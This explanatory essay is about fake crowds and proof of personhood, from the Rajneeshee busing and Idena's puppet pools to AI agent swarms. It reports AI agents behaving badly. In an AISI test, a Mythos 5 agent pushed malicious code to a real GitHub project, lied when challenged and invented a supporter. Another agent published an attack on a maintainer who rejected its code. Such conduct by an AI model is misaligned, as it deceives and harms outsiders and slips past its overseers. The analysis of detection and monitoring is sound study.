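An Oregon law requiring voters to have lived in the county for a year would have shut out the recruits, but the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down a similar Tennessee rule in *Dunn v. Blumstein* (1972). Tennessee required a year's residence in the state and three months in the county. James Blumstein moved to Nashville on 12 June 1970 to teach law, tried to register on 1 July, and was refused because he had not lived there long enough.

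The court distinguished between requiring voters to be residents and requiring them to have been residents for a long time. A state may require residency to preserve a political community. A long residency requirement denies the vote to people who are already residents and penalizes them for having moved, so a state may impose one only if it is necessary to achieve a compelling purpose.

Tennessee argued that its waiting periods prevented "colonization", in which outsiders briefly enter a county, swear falsely that they live there and swing the election. The court agreed that preventing this was a compelling purpose but found the waiting periods a poor way to do it. Someone willing to lie about living in Tennessee could also lie about how long he had lived there, so the waiting periods mainly stopped honest newcomers from voting. Officials could instead check each person's home, job, car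 registration and driving licence, and 30 days seemed ample time to do so.

Tennessee's better argument was that few people would move somewhere for an election if they had to live there for months before voting. The court replied that such people were just as unlikely to get a home or a local driving licence. That reply is less convincing when an organizer supplies the evidence of residence. The commune could give every recruit an address and something to do, which would help them meet two of Paulus's three criteria.

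Her third criterion, community involvement, was harder for the commune to supply, but it was also hard for any recent arrival to meet. Blumstein, who had been in Nashville for 19 days when he tried to register, might well have failed it. Applying the criterion strictly would bring back a residency period of unstated length.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting in *Dunn*, thought that making newcomers wait a year to learn about local problems was no more unfair than making children wait until they are 18. Both rules exclude some well-informed people, he reasoned, and the state has to draw a line somewhere. But everyone has to wait to turn 18, whereas Tennessee's rule applied only to people who moved.

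### What made the recruits different from other newcomers

The commune's motive is a poor test of who may vote, even though it is the most obvious difference. *Dunn* held that a state can't exclude residents because of how they may vote. The recruits' motives also differed from the organizer's. A homeless man who got on the bus for a bed and regular meals had moved for ordinary reasons, even if Rajneesh's followers had invited him for his vote. He could probably register under a test of his own motive, but testing the commune's motive would take away his vote because of someone else's plan.

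Coordination doesn't distinguish the recruits from other newcomers either, since armies, universities and employers also move large numbers of people into small places. Officials have good reason to investigate thousands of registration cards from one address, but each applicant may still be a resident.

The recruits' dependence on the commune is more troubling because it may have limited their control over their votes. Some said the commune withheld food, clothing and bedding from people who refused to register, and one said he was kicked and beaten. These accounts come mostly from people who had left unhappy, and The New Republic's article first appeared in Oregon Magazine, which had been very critical of the commune. Other evidence is milder. A Detroit reporter heard non-coercive loudspeaker announcements at dinner that adult citizens could register.

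Even if the worst accounts are true, dependence is a bad reason to disqualify a voter. Many people rely on an employer, landlord or relative, and refusing to register someone who has been threatened punishes the victim. A secret ballot gives dependent voters some protection, as it did in Mexico's factories. Punishing the organizer makes more sense. Tennessee, for example, made it a crime to bring fraudulent voters into the state, though that law would not apply if the people had really become residents.

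That leaves intent to stay, the test the law generally uses. Tennessee's version, which *Dunn* described with apparent approval, required an intention to remain indefinitely and some outward sign of it. Someone with no plans to leave has that intention, even if they might not stay forever, but someone who plans to leave after election day does not.

The test was hard to apply to the recruits. The free ticket home suggested a trial stay, but on 22 September the commune stopped guaranteeing the ticket to new arrivals, and some people may then have stayed because they couldn't afford to leave. Their leaving by December doesn't prove what they intended in October either, because a recruit could have hoped to stay for as long as the commune would have him. The commune left many of them in nearby towns, and the Salvation Army said it spent more than $100,000 on housing, food and tickets for them.

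### Who had the better claim

The recruits had a strong case for being allowed to vote. They were adult citizens living under the county's government, and many had no other home, so if Wasco County refused them, they might not have been able to vote anywhere. That same year a federal court in New York ruled that officials could not refuse to register people for lacking a conventional home, even if they slept on a park bench. A recruit with a bed at the ranch had better evidence of an address than someone sleeping on a bench. Officials don't normally ask who paid for a professor's move, and there is no obvious reason to treat the recruits' free bus rides differently.

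The commune's established residents also had the argument that their neighbours were using land-use law to stop them from building the town they wanted, and that elections are the lawful way to change who administers the law. If a county is allowed to keep out people who would vote for different rules, its existing majority can stay in power indefinitely.

The established residents could reply that they would have to live with the result after the recruits had gone. Tennessee had made a similar argument in *Dunn*, that students and soldiers might dominate a local election and then move away, leaving the community "bound to a course of political expediency not of its choice". The court suspected that Tennessee's real objection was to how such people would vote.

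But unlike students and soldiers, these recruits came in numbers chosen to win an election. The commune could keep sending buses until it had enough voters or ran out of money. Longtime residents could not protect themselves by persuading people or finding better candidates, because the commune could respond by bringing in more voters. This is a fair complaint against the organizer, but it doesn't show that any particular recruit was ineligible. Testing each person's intent to stay respects both the residents' complaint and the recruits' claim to vote better than banning newcomers does, provided that officials apply the test evenly and don't demand a long local history.

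A residency check would not have helped the older residents of Antelope. The Rajneesh followers who moved there had bought property and were still there more than two years later, so they had as good a claim to be residents as anyone. A few dozen of them were enough to take control of a town of 40. The county was much safer because it had 12,000 voters.

### Oregon's later deadline

The busing led Oregon to tighten its registration rules. In 1986 voters amended the state constitution to require registration at least 20 days before an election. The Ninth Circuit upheld the deadline in *Barilla v. Ervin* (1989) because it applied to all unregistered voters, new to the state or not, and gave officials time to check addresses. They checked by mailing each new voter a card, which took about 10 days to come back if the post office couldn't deliver it.

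Barbara Roberts, who succeeded Paulus as secretary of state, testified that fraud had not been a problem under the old system, though she agreed that restoring public confidence was worthwhile. *Oregon election law's Rajneeshee hangover*, an editorial in The Bulletin, a local newspaper, calls the deadline a minor barrier to voting.

The deadline would not have stopped the plan that inspired it, because the commune had submitted its 3,000 voter registration cards by 17 October 1984, 20 days before the election. Mailing a card to each recruit would not have exposed them either, because they were living at the ranch and could have received it.

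## Idena: verified people, accounts run by others

Officials in Wasco County could question each new voter face to face. An online system usually knows its participants only through their messages, so it needs another way to tell whether two accounts belong to two people. Idena, launched in August 2019, is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain without a central owner. It seems to have told people apart well, since nearly every account had a real person behind it. But by May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40 per cent of the accounts.

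### Telling strangers apart without a certifier

Douceur analysed this problem in 2002 with a model in which computers interact only by exchanging messages. The model favours the defenders, because every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. Even so, a computer sees only identities, such as cryptographic keys, and must work out how many separate participants are behind them.

A central certifier can solve the problem by checking each participant and issuing one identity to each. Some systems depend on a certifier implicitly. For example, a network that identifies machines by their internet addresses relies on the organizations that allocate addresses, and loses its protection if one machine can easily obtain many.

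Without a certifier, two participants can directly prove they are different only by doing something that one could not do alone. A system might send each identity a hard computing puzzle with a time limit. But an attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest participant can pass as ρ participants, so a system that admits ordinary phones can't stop someone with the power of 1,000 phones from claiming 1,000 identities. The system must also test all identities at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine and create any number of identities.

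Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers doesn't remove these weaknesses. If ten vouchers are enough, an attacker with ten accepted identities can vouch for any number of others. An attacker can also exploit honest vouchers who test newcomers at different times. If there are 1,000 honest participants, the attacker could divide them into 100 groups of ten and present a different identity to each group in turn, gaining 100 identities. Preventing these attacks would require participants with nearly equal resources and coordinated tests of everyone at once, which Douceur considered unrealistic in a large system.

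### Picture puzzles at the same moment

Idena came closer to meeting these conditions by testing human attention, which varies much less than computing power. Every one to three weeks, all participants logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of photos in two orders, one that told a story and one that made no sense. Other participants had made the puzzles from random pairs of words.

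In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman report that bots failed to create accounts between Idena's launch and May 2022. From anecdotes, they estimate that a few unusually quick people could keep two accounts, or very rarely three. In August 2022 Idena began adding noise to the puzzle pictures to hinder image-recognition software. Today's AI models could probably solve the original puzzles.

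A participant needed an invitation and four successful sessions to reach full status, and lost it after missing or failing several. Participants earned Idena's cryptocurrency for solving puzzles and for running a node, a computer that helps maintain the blockchain. Each node had one vote on changes to the system. If everyone ran one node, each person would have one vote and earn roughly equal rewards.

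Idena also discouraged people from selling their accounts. It locked away 20 per cent of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's private key, the secret code that controls it, could withdraw this money by giving up the account's verified status. A seller could keep a copy of the key and do this straight after the sale, so a buyer risked losing both the money and the status.

### How the researchers found the operators

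The first warning was that groups of accounts sent their earnings to a single address at the same moment, which suggested that one program was using all their private keys. The money then went to cryptocurrency exchanges and did not return. Altered versions of Idena's software also appeared, which hid the keys from the people solving the puzzles. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about recruiting more than 500 people, who were paid in local currency to solve puzzles or find others to solve them.

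Idena tried to get these groups to operate openly. From March 2021, accounts could join a declared pool, whose operator ran one node for all of them and decided how to share their rewards. The operator did not need their private keys. In return, the whole pool had only one vote.

This also made pools cheaper to run, because a group of 500 accounts now paid for one node instead of 500 while earning the same rewards. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22 to 61 per cent, and the share outside pools fell from 62 to 27 per cent.

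Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that the operators still held their members' keys:

- Accounts in a pool joined or closed at the same time, or one immediately after another.
- Accounts handed over rewards they had earned before joining, when the operator had not yet provided any service.
- When an account closed, its locked savings went to the operator.
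- Operators kept the pool's rewards and often sent them to an exchange.

All 31 pools showed all these signs, with minor exceptions. The researchers treated pools that transferred money to each other as one entity, which left 23. In May 2022 these 23 entities made up less than 0.6 per cent of the network's distinct entities but controlled at least about 40 per cent of accounts and the distribution of about 48 per cent of rewards. Three entities controlled about 19 per cent of accounts and 24 per cent of rewards. One was Russian and another Indonesian. The researchers could not identify the third's origins.

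Transfers between pools are imperfect evidence of a shared owner, since separate operators might trade with each other. If some links are wrong, there were more than 23 operators, but together they still controlled about 40 per cent of accounts. That percentage may be too low, because the researchers did not check 84 smaller pools that together held about 21.5 per cent of accounts. An operator could also have avoided detection by running a separate node for each account and varying the transactions.

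### Cooperation or puppeteering

Someone who understands the system might still let a relative or specialist run their node and exchange their cryptocurrency, since both take effort, so sharing a key doesn't prove exploitation. The blockchain would record the same transactions whether or not the person was exploited. The researchers therefore distinguish cooperation from puppeteering by what participants know and control. "Strong puppets" do not know that their account has a key, and "semi-strong puppets" know the key but not its significance. Cooperators understand the arrangement and can hold the operator accountable.

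The researchers conclude that the large pools were mostly puppeteering. After March 2021 participants could join a pool without sharing their keys, so those who understood the risk had little reason to share them. The researchers found no operators offering publicly to look after keys, no lawsuits and no complaints from members about broken agreements. Operators with about 14 per cent of the network's accounts admitted paying people to solve puzzles. An Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part, though it is unclear whether they were paid or thought it was a game.

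The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because a participant in Indonesia may never have heard of Idena's online forum, and one happy with the pay would not have complained. The study relies on transactions and messages, mostly from operators, so it can't show how many participants understood what they had given up. The evidence that operators controlled the accounts is much stronger, and in a vote, control matters more than whether participants feel cheated or well paid.

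The study also doesn't measure what operators paid. The reward per account ranged from $1.60 to $98 a round between January 2020 and May 2022, with a median of $14. The researchers assume that participants earned at least local wages, which they estimate at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. At those rates, 15 minutes of work would have cost an operator about 18 to 55 cents, so nearly all of a $14 reward would have been profit before other costs.

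Two of the three authors, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman, hold Idena tokens, and Nikulin is also a founder. Puja Ohlhaver holds none and received no payment for the study. Nikulin's position probably helped the authors obtain private messages. As a founder, he has little reason to exaggerate how badly his network failed but more reason to overstate what worked, so the claims that bots never got in and that the later redesign helped need independent checks.

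### The crisis and the change of design

By May 2022 the pools threatened Idena's survival. Large operators sold their cryptocurrency as soon as they received it, which pushed down the price. The number of nodes had fallen to about a tenth of the number of accounts, which made the network easier to attack. An operator could also have gained votes by taking accounts out of a pool and giving each its own node, though the new votes would have taken three rounds to come into effect.

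Because each pool had one vote, participants outside the pools could outvote them. Accounts outside pools made up 27 per cent of the total but had about 89 per cent of the votes, while pools of more than 15 accounts had about 2.4 per cent. The independent participants voted to adopt "sublinear identity staking", under which an account's rewards rise with the amount it has locked up, but less than proportionally. This gave up the goal of equal rewards for every person. Ohlhaver and colleagues say the change made puppeteering less attractive but caused other problems.

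The voting rule worked partly because the operators cared more about money than votes. An operator who wanted votes could have kept the accounts out of declared pools and paid for separate nodes. The rule also disadvantaged honest participants, since a family of five who shared a node for convenience had only one vote between them.

### Why vote buying escapes technical checks

Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish between keeping out bots ("de jure" Sybil resistance) and keeping out people who act on instructions like bots ("de facto" resistance). Idena largely achieved the first but not the second. The researchers argue that de facto resistance can't be separated from preventing collusion, because both depend on whether participants make their own decisions.

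But they define a puppet too broadly, as someone whose beliefs and desires are correlated with those of a more powerful person. By that definition, a worker who follows her union's advice might be a puppet, even though she could ignore it in the voting booth. A participant whose operator has the only key can't change her vote, so control of the key is a better test of whose vote it is.

Two cryptographic defences against vote buying don't stop an operator who holds the account holder's key. The first prevents voters from proving how they voted, so a buyer can't check that they voted as agreed. An operator casts the vote personally and needs no such proof. The second requires proof that the voter can use her key freely and has not locked it in hardware that will vote only as the buyer wants. An operator can truthfully provide that proof.

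The bargain may consist of a conversation and a cash payment, which leave no record in the system. Making accounts harder to sell can even encourage such bargains. In Idena, the locked savings made buying an account risky, so operators paid people for their time and kept control of the keys.

### Personhood credentials

A central certifier could replace Idena's puzzles, but participants might then have to reveal who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way to avoid this. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives her only one credential. She then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a claim without revealing anything else, to show a website that her credential is valid. The website can check that she has not used it there before, but it doesn't learn her name and can't link her to accounts elsewhere,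 even with the issuer's help.

AI can't obtain a credential by itself because the check includes an offline step, such as appearing in person or presenting a passport. The credential's cryptography also prevents forgery. The paper favours having several issuers so that nobody depends on a single one. But the limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so a website that accepts five issuers might let one person open five accounts.

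A credential shows that an issuer believed its original holder was a unique person, but not who controls it now. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI. They recommend that holders verify again at regular intervals. Idena required this every one to three weeks, but operators paid people to come back. Repeated checks hinder a buyer who has lost contact with the seller much more than an operator who pays the same people every time.

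The stronger argument for credentials is that they limit the scale of deception. The student in the FCC case posed as millions of people without recruiting anyone. Idena's three largest operators had about 3,000 accounts between them and needed a real person for nearly every one. That is a large improvement, but those accounts were still almost a fifth of Idena's network, so a small electorate remains vulnerable even when every fake vote requires a human recruit.

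Credentials can also exclude genuine people. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. But a well-designed system could help people who currently can't prove themselves online. Privacy is limited because websites can still track people through their browsers, even if the credential reveals nothing.

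The issuer could secretly create credentials for people who do not exist, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Having several issuers gives dissidents more options, but websites must then trust more organizations, and a single corrupt issuer could create any number of fake people.

### World's iris scans in 2026

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues credentials based on iris scans. Several authors of *Personhood credentials*, including Adler and Hitzig, worked at OpenAI, though the paper does not endorse any particular system. World's scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises to check that they are human and have not enrolled before. A company executive said this spring that 18 million people had been scanned, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t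 buying it*. A later article from the same publication, *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*, gives 450 million sign-ups, which is hard to reconcile with 18 million scans.

Some people have reportedly sold their World accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 reports of sellers on Chinese websites offering credentials from Cambodia and Kenya, allegedly for $30. Those reports are too old to show how common sales are now. World has since added ways to replace a key and recover an account. If sellers can reclaim their accounts, buyers should be willing to pay less for them, as with Idena's locked savings. World can also use face checks to confirm that the holder is present. This makes renting an account less convenient, but an operator could still pay the holder to appear.

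In March 2026 the company behind World ID introduced AgentKit, which lets AI agents act on behalf of verified people, so a World ID doesn't always mean that a person is making each decision. A website can learn that an agent acts for a real person, but not whether that person read or agreed with everything the agent wrote.

World says it does not store names, images or biometric templates. Regulators in several countries, including Spain, Brazil and South Korea, have still banned it or taken enforcement action. In Kenya, the data protection authority found that the company had failed to assess the privacy risks before scanning people, and that offering cryptocurrency for scans broke the requirement that people give their data voluntarily. In January 2026 Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another* reported that the authority had confirmed the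 deletion of the Kenyan data.

The company now wants businesses to pay for its checks, which creates another problem of consent. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it made World ID available to Zoom's business customers and offered to put Orbs in clients' offices. Employees may find it harder to refuse a scan requested by their boss than one offered by a stranger in exchange for cryptocurrency. Early partners include Pantera Capital and Bain Capital, but Pantera and Bain's crypto arm have bought World's token, so their adoption is weak evidence that the system is reliable. World is also marketing its checks to banks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

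### In-person events and resistance to coercion

The computer scientist Bryan Ford, whose work Ohlhaver and colleagues cite, proposes a method that needs neither identity documents nor iris scans. At his "pseudonym parties", people gather at the same time, in one place or several, and each leaves with one anonymous token. Nobody can attend two events at once, so the method meets Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests, and better AI does not weaken it. But people who are ill, caring for someone or at work may not be able to come. Participants also need to watch the organizers, who could otherwise hand out extra tokens.

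An operator could still wait outside and buy the tokens. One defence, developed for electronic voting, gives each person decoys along with the real token in a private booth. The decoys look genuine, but votes cast with them do not count. Someone under threat can hand over a decoy and later vote with the real token, and a buyer cannot reliably tell whether a token is real.

This defence depends on people knowing which token is real and wanting to keep it. That may be true of a voter whose employer threatens her, but it is less likely for participants like those in Idena's large pools, who may not have known they had a vote. They might hand over the real token because nobody had explained the difference, or because they would rather have the money.

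## AI agents that pose as a crowd

Idena's operators had to recruit a real person for nearly every account because the network counted accounts. Someone who needs to persuade only one person can do so with two or three invented people, as seems to have happened in the xz Utils affair.

xz Utils is a free program for compressing files that many versions of Linux include. In 2022 a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained it, so he decided which changes to accept. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending him useful changes since the previous year. Then people Collin did not know began to complain on the project's mailing list. One, Jigar Kumar, wrote that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Another, Dennis Ens, suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually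 gave Jia Tan more authority, including the power to publish new versions. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered that recent versions contained a hidden way into other people's computers.

Nobody has publicly shown who ran these accounts. Investigators infer that whoever was behind Jia Tan also controlled Kumar and Ens, because the two had almost no other presence online, pushed for the change Jia Tan needed and then disappeared. Many also suspect a government, mainly because the operation took more than two years. The evidence that the accounts were linked is stronger than the evidence for a government, but not conclusive, since real users of volunteer projects can be as impatient as Kumar and Ens were.

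The complaints had no formal weight, and Collin could have ignored them. But he heard from few users, so two or three accounts could seem to represent many users.

### An AI agent that invented supporters

In July 2026 an AI agent used the same tactic on another maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing how well AI models could attack computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding protected data. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, instead tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where developers share software.

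Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a public warning. *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters story on NDTV, reports that the agent denied the accusation through the account that had submitted the code. It then created a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to agree that the code was safe and press the maintainer to accept it. According to The Record, the agent timed its fake endorsements to look like independent feedback.

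Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check the code, then stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change. Demir had assumed he was arguing with a human hacker, but AISI had records of the agent's actions. Unlike the xz investigators, it did not have to infer who was behind the accounts.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, in 10 of the runs (about 8 per cent). Two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). Most were part of one agent's sustained effort, so the fake supporters may have appeared in only one of the 122 runs.

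The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI gave the agents open internet access, switched off filters that normally block cyberattacks, and did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible by the permitted means, though agents misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. The results therefore don't show how often a publicly available agent would invent supporters. But filters for cyberattacks might not stop an agent from inventing support for something harmless, such as a planning application.

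The low overall rate may also reflect how few runs reached the point where an attack seemed useful. Anthropic later replayed the incident from one point in the record, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). In AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often dismissed its real targets as simulated, for reasons that did not support that conclusion, and that other models also attacked outsiders in simulations.

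In the frauds described earlier, a person chose to deceive. AISI had only set a task, and the agent invented supporters to complete it. A law against knowing deception, such as California's SB 1159, would be hard to apply to an agent's owner who neither wanted nor knew about the fake supporters.

Demir and the maintainer could protect the project by examining the code, however many accounts vouched for it. The South Coast air board had no equivalent check, because it couldn't tell from reading an email whether the person named in it opposed a rule.

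### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

AI agents can also appear to be a crowd in their own right. Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that opened in early 2026, advertised itself as a social network "built exclusively for AI agents" (Carrier Management, 2026). Its bots seemed to swap code and gossip about their owners. The site had 1.5 million registered agents, so readers could easily see the posts as the opinions of a new AI community.

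The cloud security company Wiz found that the accounts belonged to a much smaller number of people. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary users and within minutes found a way into its entire database. The database listed only 17,000 human owners, or about one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register millions of agents automatically, and people could post while pretending to be agents. Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli as writing that the site couldn't tell whether an agent was AI or "just a human with a script".

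The average of 88 agents per owner doesn't measure how evenly the agents were distributed. If every owner but one had a single agent, the last would have had nearly 1.5 million. Some registered agents may never have posted. There could also have been fewer than 17,000 people if some had registered as several owners.

Fortune reports that the vast majority of the agents were not autonomous at all, but the ratio of agents to people can't establish that, because someone could start 88 agents and leave them to act without further instructions. The ratio does show that the number of agents was a poor measure of how many people had set them up.

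The names on the posts were unreliable too. Wiz could have obtained about 1.5 million access tokens, which agents used to prove their identity. Anyone with an agent's token could act as that agent and edit or delete its posts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*.

If 880 agents endorsed an idea, they might have been following instructions from ten owners or only one. People might have written some of the posts as jokes. Even if the agents wrote every post themselves, they might have agreed because they ran on the same model. To show that Moltbook's agents shared a view of their own, a researcher would need to know who owned each agent, what the owner had told it and which model it used.

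### Whether agents can disagree independently

Agents with the same owner can disagree. An owner might tell half of them to defend a proposal and the other half to attack it, but then the owner has chosen both positions and how many agents argue for each. Even without such instructions, the agents may share information and goals. If the answers of 88 agents have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as the average of about two independent answers.

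Agents with different owners may still share a model. Models usually generate text partly at random, so copies can answer the same question differently and look more independent than they are. Suppose a model, asked whether blasting will dry up a particular spring, answers yes 70 per cent of the time. If 1,000 copies are asked, a majority will almost certainly answer yes, whether or not the spring will dry up. Asking more copies gives a better estimate of how often the model answers yes, but no new information about the spring.

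If many copies of Mythos 5 had voted on whether to begin the attack, and each had voted as it acted in Anthropic's replays, the majority would almost always have chosen to attack. The three other models would have voted against it. A mixed group is therefore safer in a case like this, but only when the models make different mistakes.

Agents that share a model can still contribute separate evidence if their owners give them separate information. If 1,000 farmers each supply readings from their own wells, their agents can report 1,000 observations, though a flaw in how the model interprets the readings would still affect every report. If each farmer tells an agent how to vote, the votes express the wishes of 1,000 people, but if the farmers all let the model decide, the votes mostly reflect the model's tendency.

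Running agents separately does not guarantee that they act independently either. In AISI's tests, one agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

Agents that interact might eventually develop norms that no owner chose. Such a group would have a better claim to be a community than a set of accounts following one person's instructions. Moltbook's registration figures don't show whether this has happened.

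### The argument about synthetic consensus

The fake users in the xz and AISI cases tried to influence one maintainer. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could target a whole public in a similar way. Their article appeared in *Science* in January 2026 and has 22 authors from fields including computer science and psychology.

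"How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy" defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and work towards shared goals while varying what they write. The agents adjust to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

Such a swarm could create what the paper calls "synthetic consensus". Its agents would join many separate communities and learn how each one talks. They would introduce the same claim in different words and like one another's posts. Readers would then see apparently unconnected groups agreeing, perhaps across political lines. Because people judge partly by what their peers seem to think, some would accept the claim and repeat it. Some support would then remain even if the fake accounts were removed, because real people would now hold the view.

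Parts of this have already happened. Schroeder and colleagues cite studies in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans, and laboratory experiments in which AI changed people's deeply held beliefs. They say deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin operation called the Pravda network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently to get them into AI models' training data.

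None of these examples involves a swarm convincing the public that a false consensus exists. That is still a forecast, as are the article's scenarios of one operator running thousands of personas and of agents testing millions of variations on a message. According to the article, the harms depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

The article also cites contrary evidence from 2016, when Russia's Internet Research Agency used human-run Twitter accounts to try to influence Americans. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI could overcome the cost and slow pace of an operation run by people, and that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust.

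Lower costs would help only if cost was the main obstacle. The 2016 figures suggest that getting attention was also hard, and more posts don't give people more time to read them. An agent that spent months earning a community's trust might get that attention, but a laboratory experiment can't show that it would, because participants have already agreed to pay attention. However, finding no change in opinions or turnout doesn't rule out a change in what people thought others believed, which is the first effect a synthetic consensus would have.

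People may also adapt. Schroeder and colleagues expect some to become more sceptical or move to smaller groups, and others to rely more on established news outlets. This would make fake crowds less persuasive, but it could hurt genuine ones too.

### Detecting improbable coordination

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor accounts continuously for coordination that would be unlikely if the accounts were independent, and they want this monitoring to be publicly audited. Platforms would not have to decide which opinions are true. Because operators will adapt, Schroeder and colleagues aim to make swarms more expensive and easier to discover, and do not expect to stop them all.

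A simple test might compare the links that accounts post. If 1,000 links are circulating and two accounts each post ten chosen at random, the chance that they have at least five in common is about 1 in 130 million. But a platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs of accounts, so about 3,800 pairs would match this closely by chance. A detector therefore needs stronger evidence than a single matching pair, such as a large group of accounts that repeatedly match one another.

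Real people also don't choose links at random. Members of a union or a church may share the same article within minutes because someone sent it to all of them. The ten villages around Sijimali that rejected the mine might have looked just as suspicious. A swarm can vary its wording and timing, so a strict detector may catch more genuine campaigns than carefully run fake ones.

An unusual pattern is therefore a better reason to investigate accounts than to delete them. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms label suspicious posts and let users choose whether to hide them. They also want platforms to disclose when they flag an account, provide a way to correct mistakes, and give independent researchers access to data. Governments could misuse mandatory detection against opponents, but platforms have a reason to do too little voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the activity that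 brings in revenue.

### Tying agents to their owners

Another approach is to record who is responsible for each agent. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under a policy that a human must understand any new code. The agent then published an article attacking his character. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the agent's owner was unknown.

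The operator later came forward anonymously, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He said he had not asked for the article or read it before the agent published it, though he left the agent running for six days afterwards. He had also switched between models from different companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Only one agent was involved, but the same secrecy would make it hard to tell whether 20 agents criticizing Shambaugh had 20 owners or one.

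Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose an identity system for agents that combines four kinds of evidence:

- a digital fingerprint of the underlying model
- a record of how the agent normally behaves
- a cryptographic key that proves a message came from that agent
- a signed, time-limited authorization from a human who is responsible for it

The first two are meant to reveal when someone secretly replaces the model, so they might have flagged Rathbun. The key would stop others from impersonating an agent unless they obtained it, as they could have obtained Moltbook's tokens. But Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can copy models and register valid identities at almost no cost, so a valid key doesn't show that an agent is independent of others with valid keys.

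Knowing which human authorized each agent would help someone judge the size of a crowd. A site could display how many owners a set of agents has, or give each owner one vote however many agents they run. On Moltbook, one vote per owner would have reduced 1.5 million votes to at most 17,000. The site would still need proof of personhood to stop one person from registering as several owners, and even that would not stop an operator from recruiting people to lend their names, as operators did on Idena.

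No common system for identifying AI agents exists yet. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that other safeguards depend on. They also point out that no central authority governs all the agents on the open internet, so an organization that registers its own agents can't make others do the same.

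Ownership records also fail when an agent poses as a human, as with "Lena Brandt". To prevent that, GitHub would have to verify human users as well as agents. Schroeder and colleagues support stronger identity checks but acknowledge the drawbacks already seen with personhood credentials, such as excluding people without identity documents.

An agent needs monitoring even when its owner is known. AISI was responsible for its agent and had the records that connected the fake accounts, but nobody monitored the test closely enough to stop them. Its security team noticed only when unusual data left AISI's systems. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's unauthorized actions during a test, before outsiders like Demir have to deal with them.

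## Voting and funding rules when participants can be duplicated

AISI could trace fake supporters to its own agent because it had the agent's records. The organizers of online votes and donation drives rarely have such records, and some fake accounts will get past any check. Economists and computer scientists have therefore studied how well voting and funding rules can work when organizers can't tell how many participants are real.

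### Quadratic funding

Public goods, such as free software, benefit many people whether or not they pay. Each user has a reason to let others pay, so voluntary donations fall short. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a sponsor top up the donations. Under their formula, now usually called quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

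F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If one person gives $100, the project receives $100 and the sponsor adds nothing. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives 100², or $10,000, and the sponsor pays $9,900 of it.

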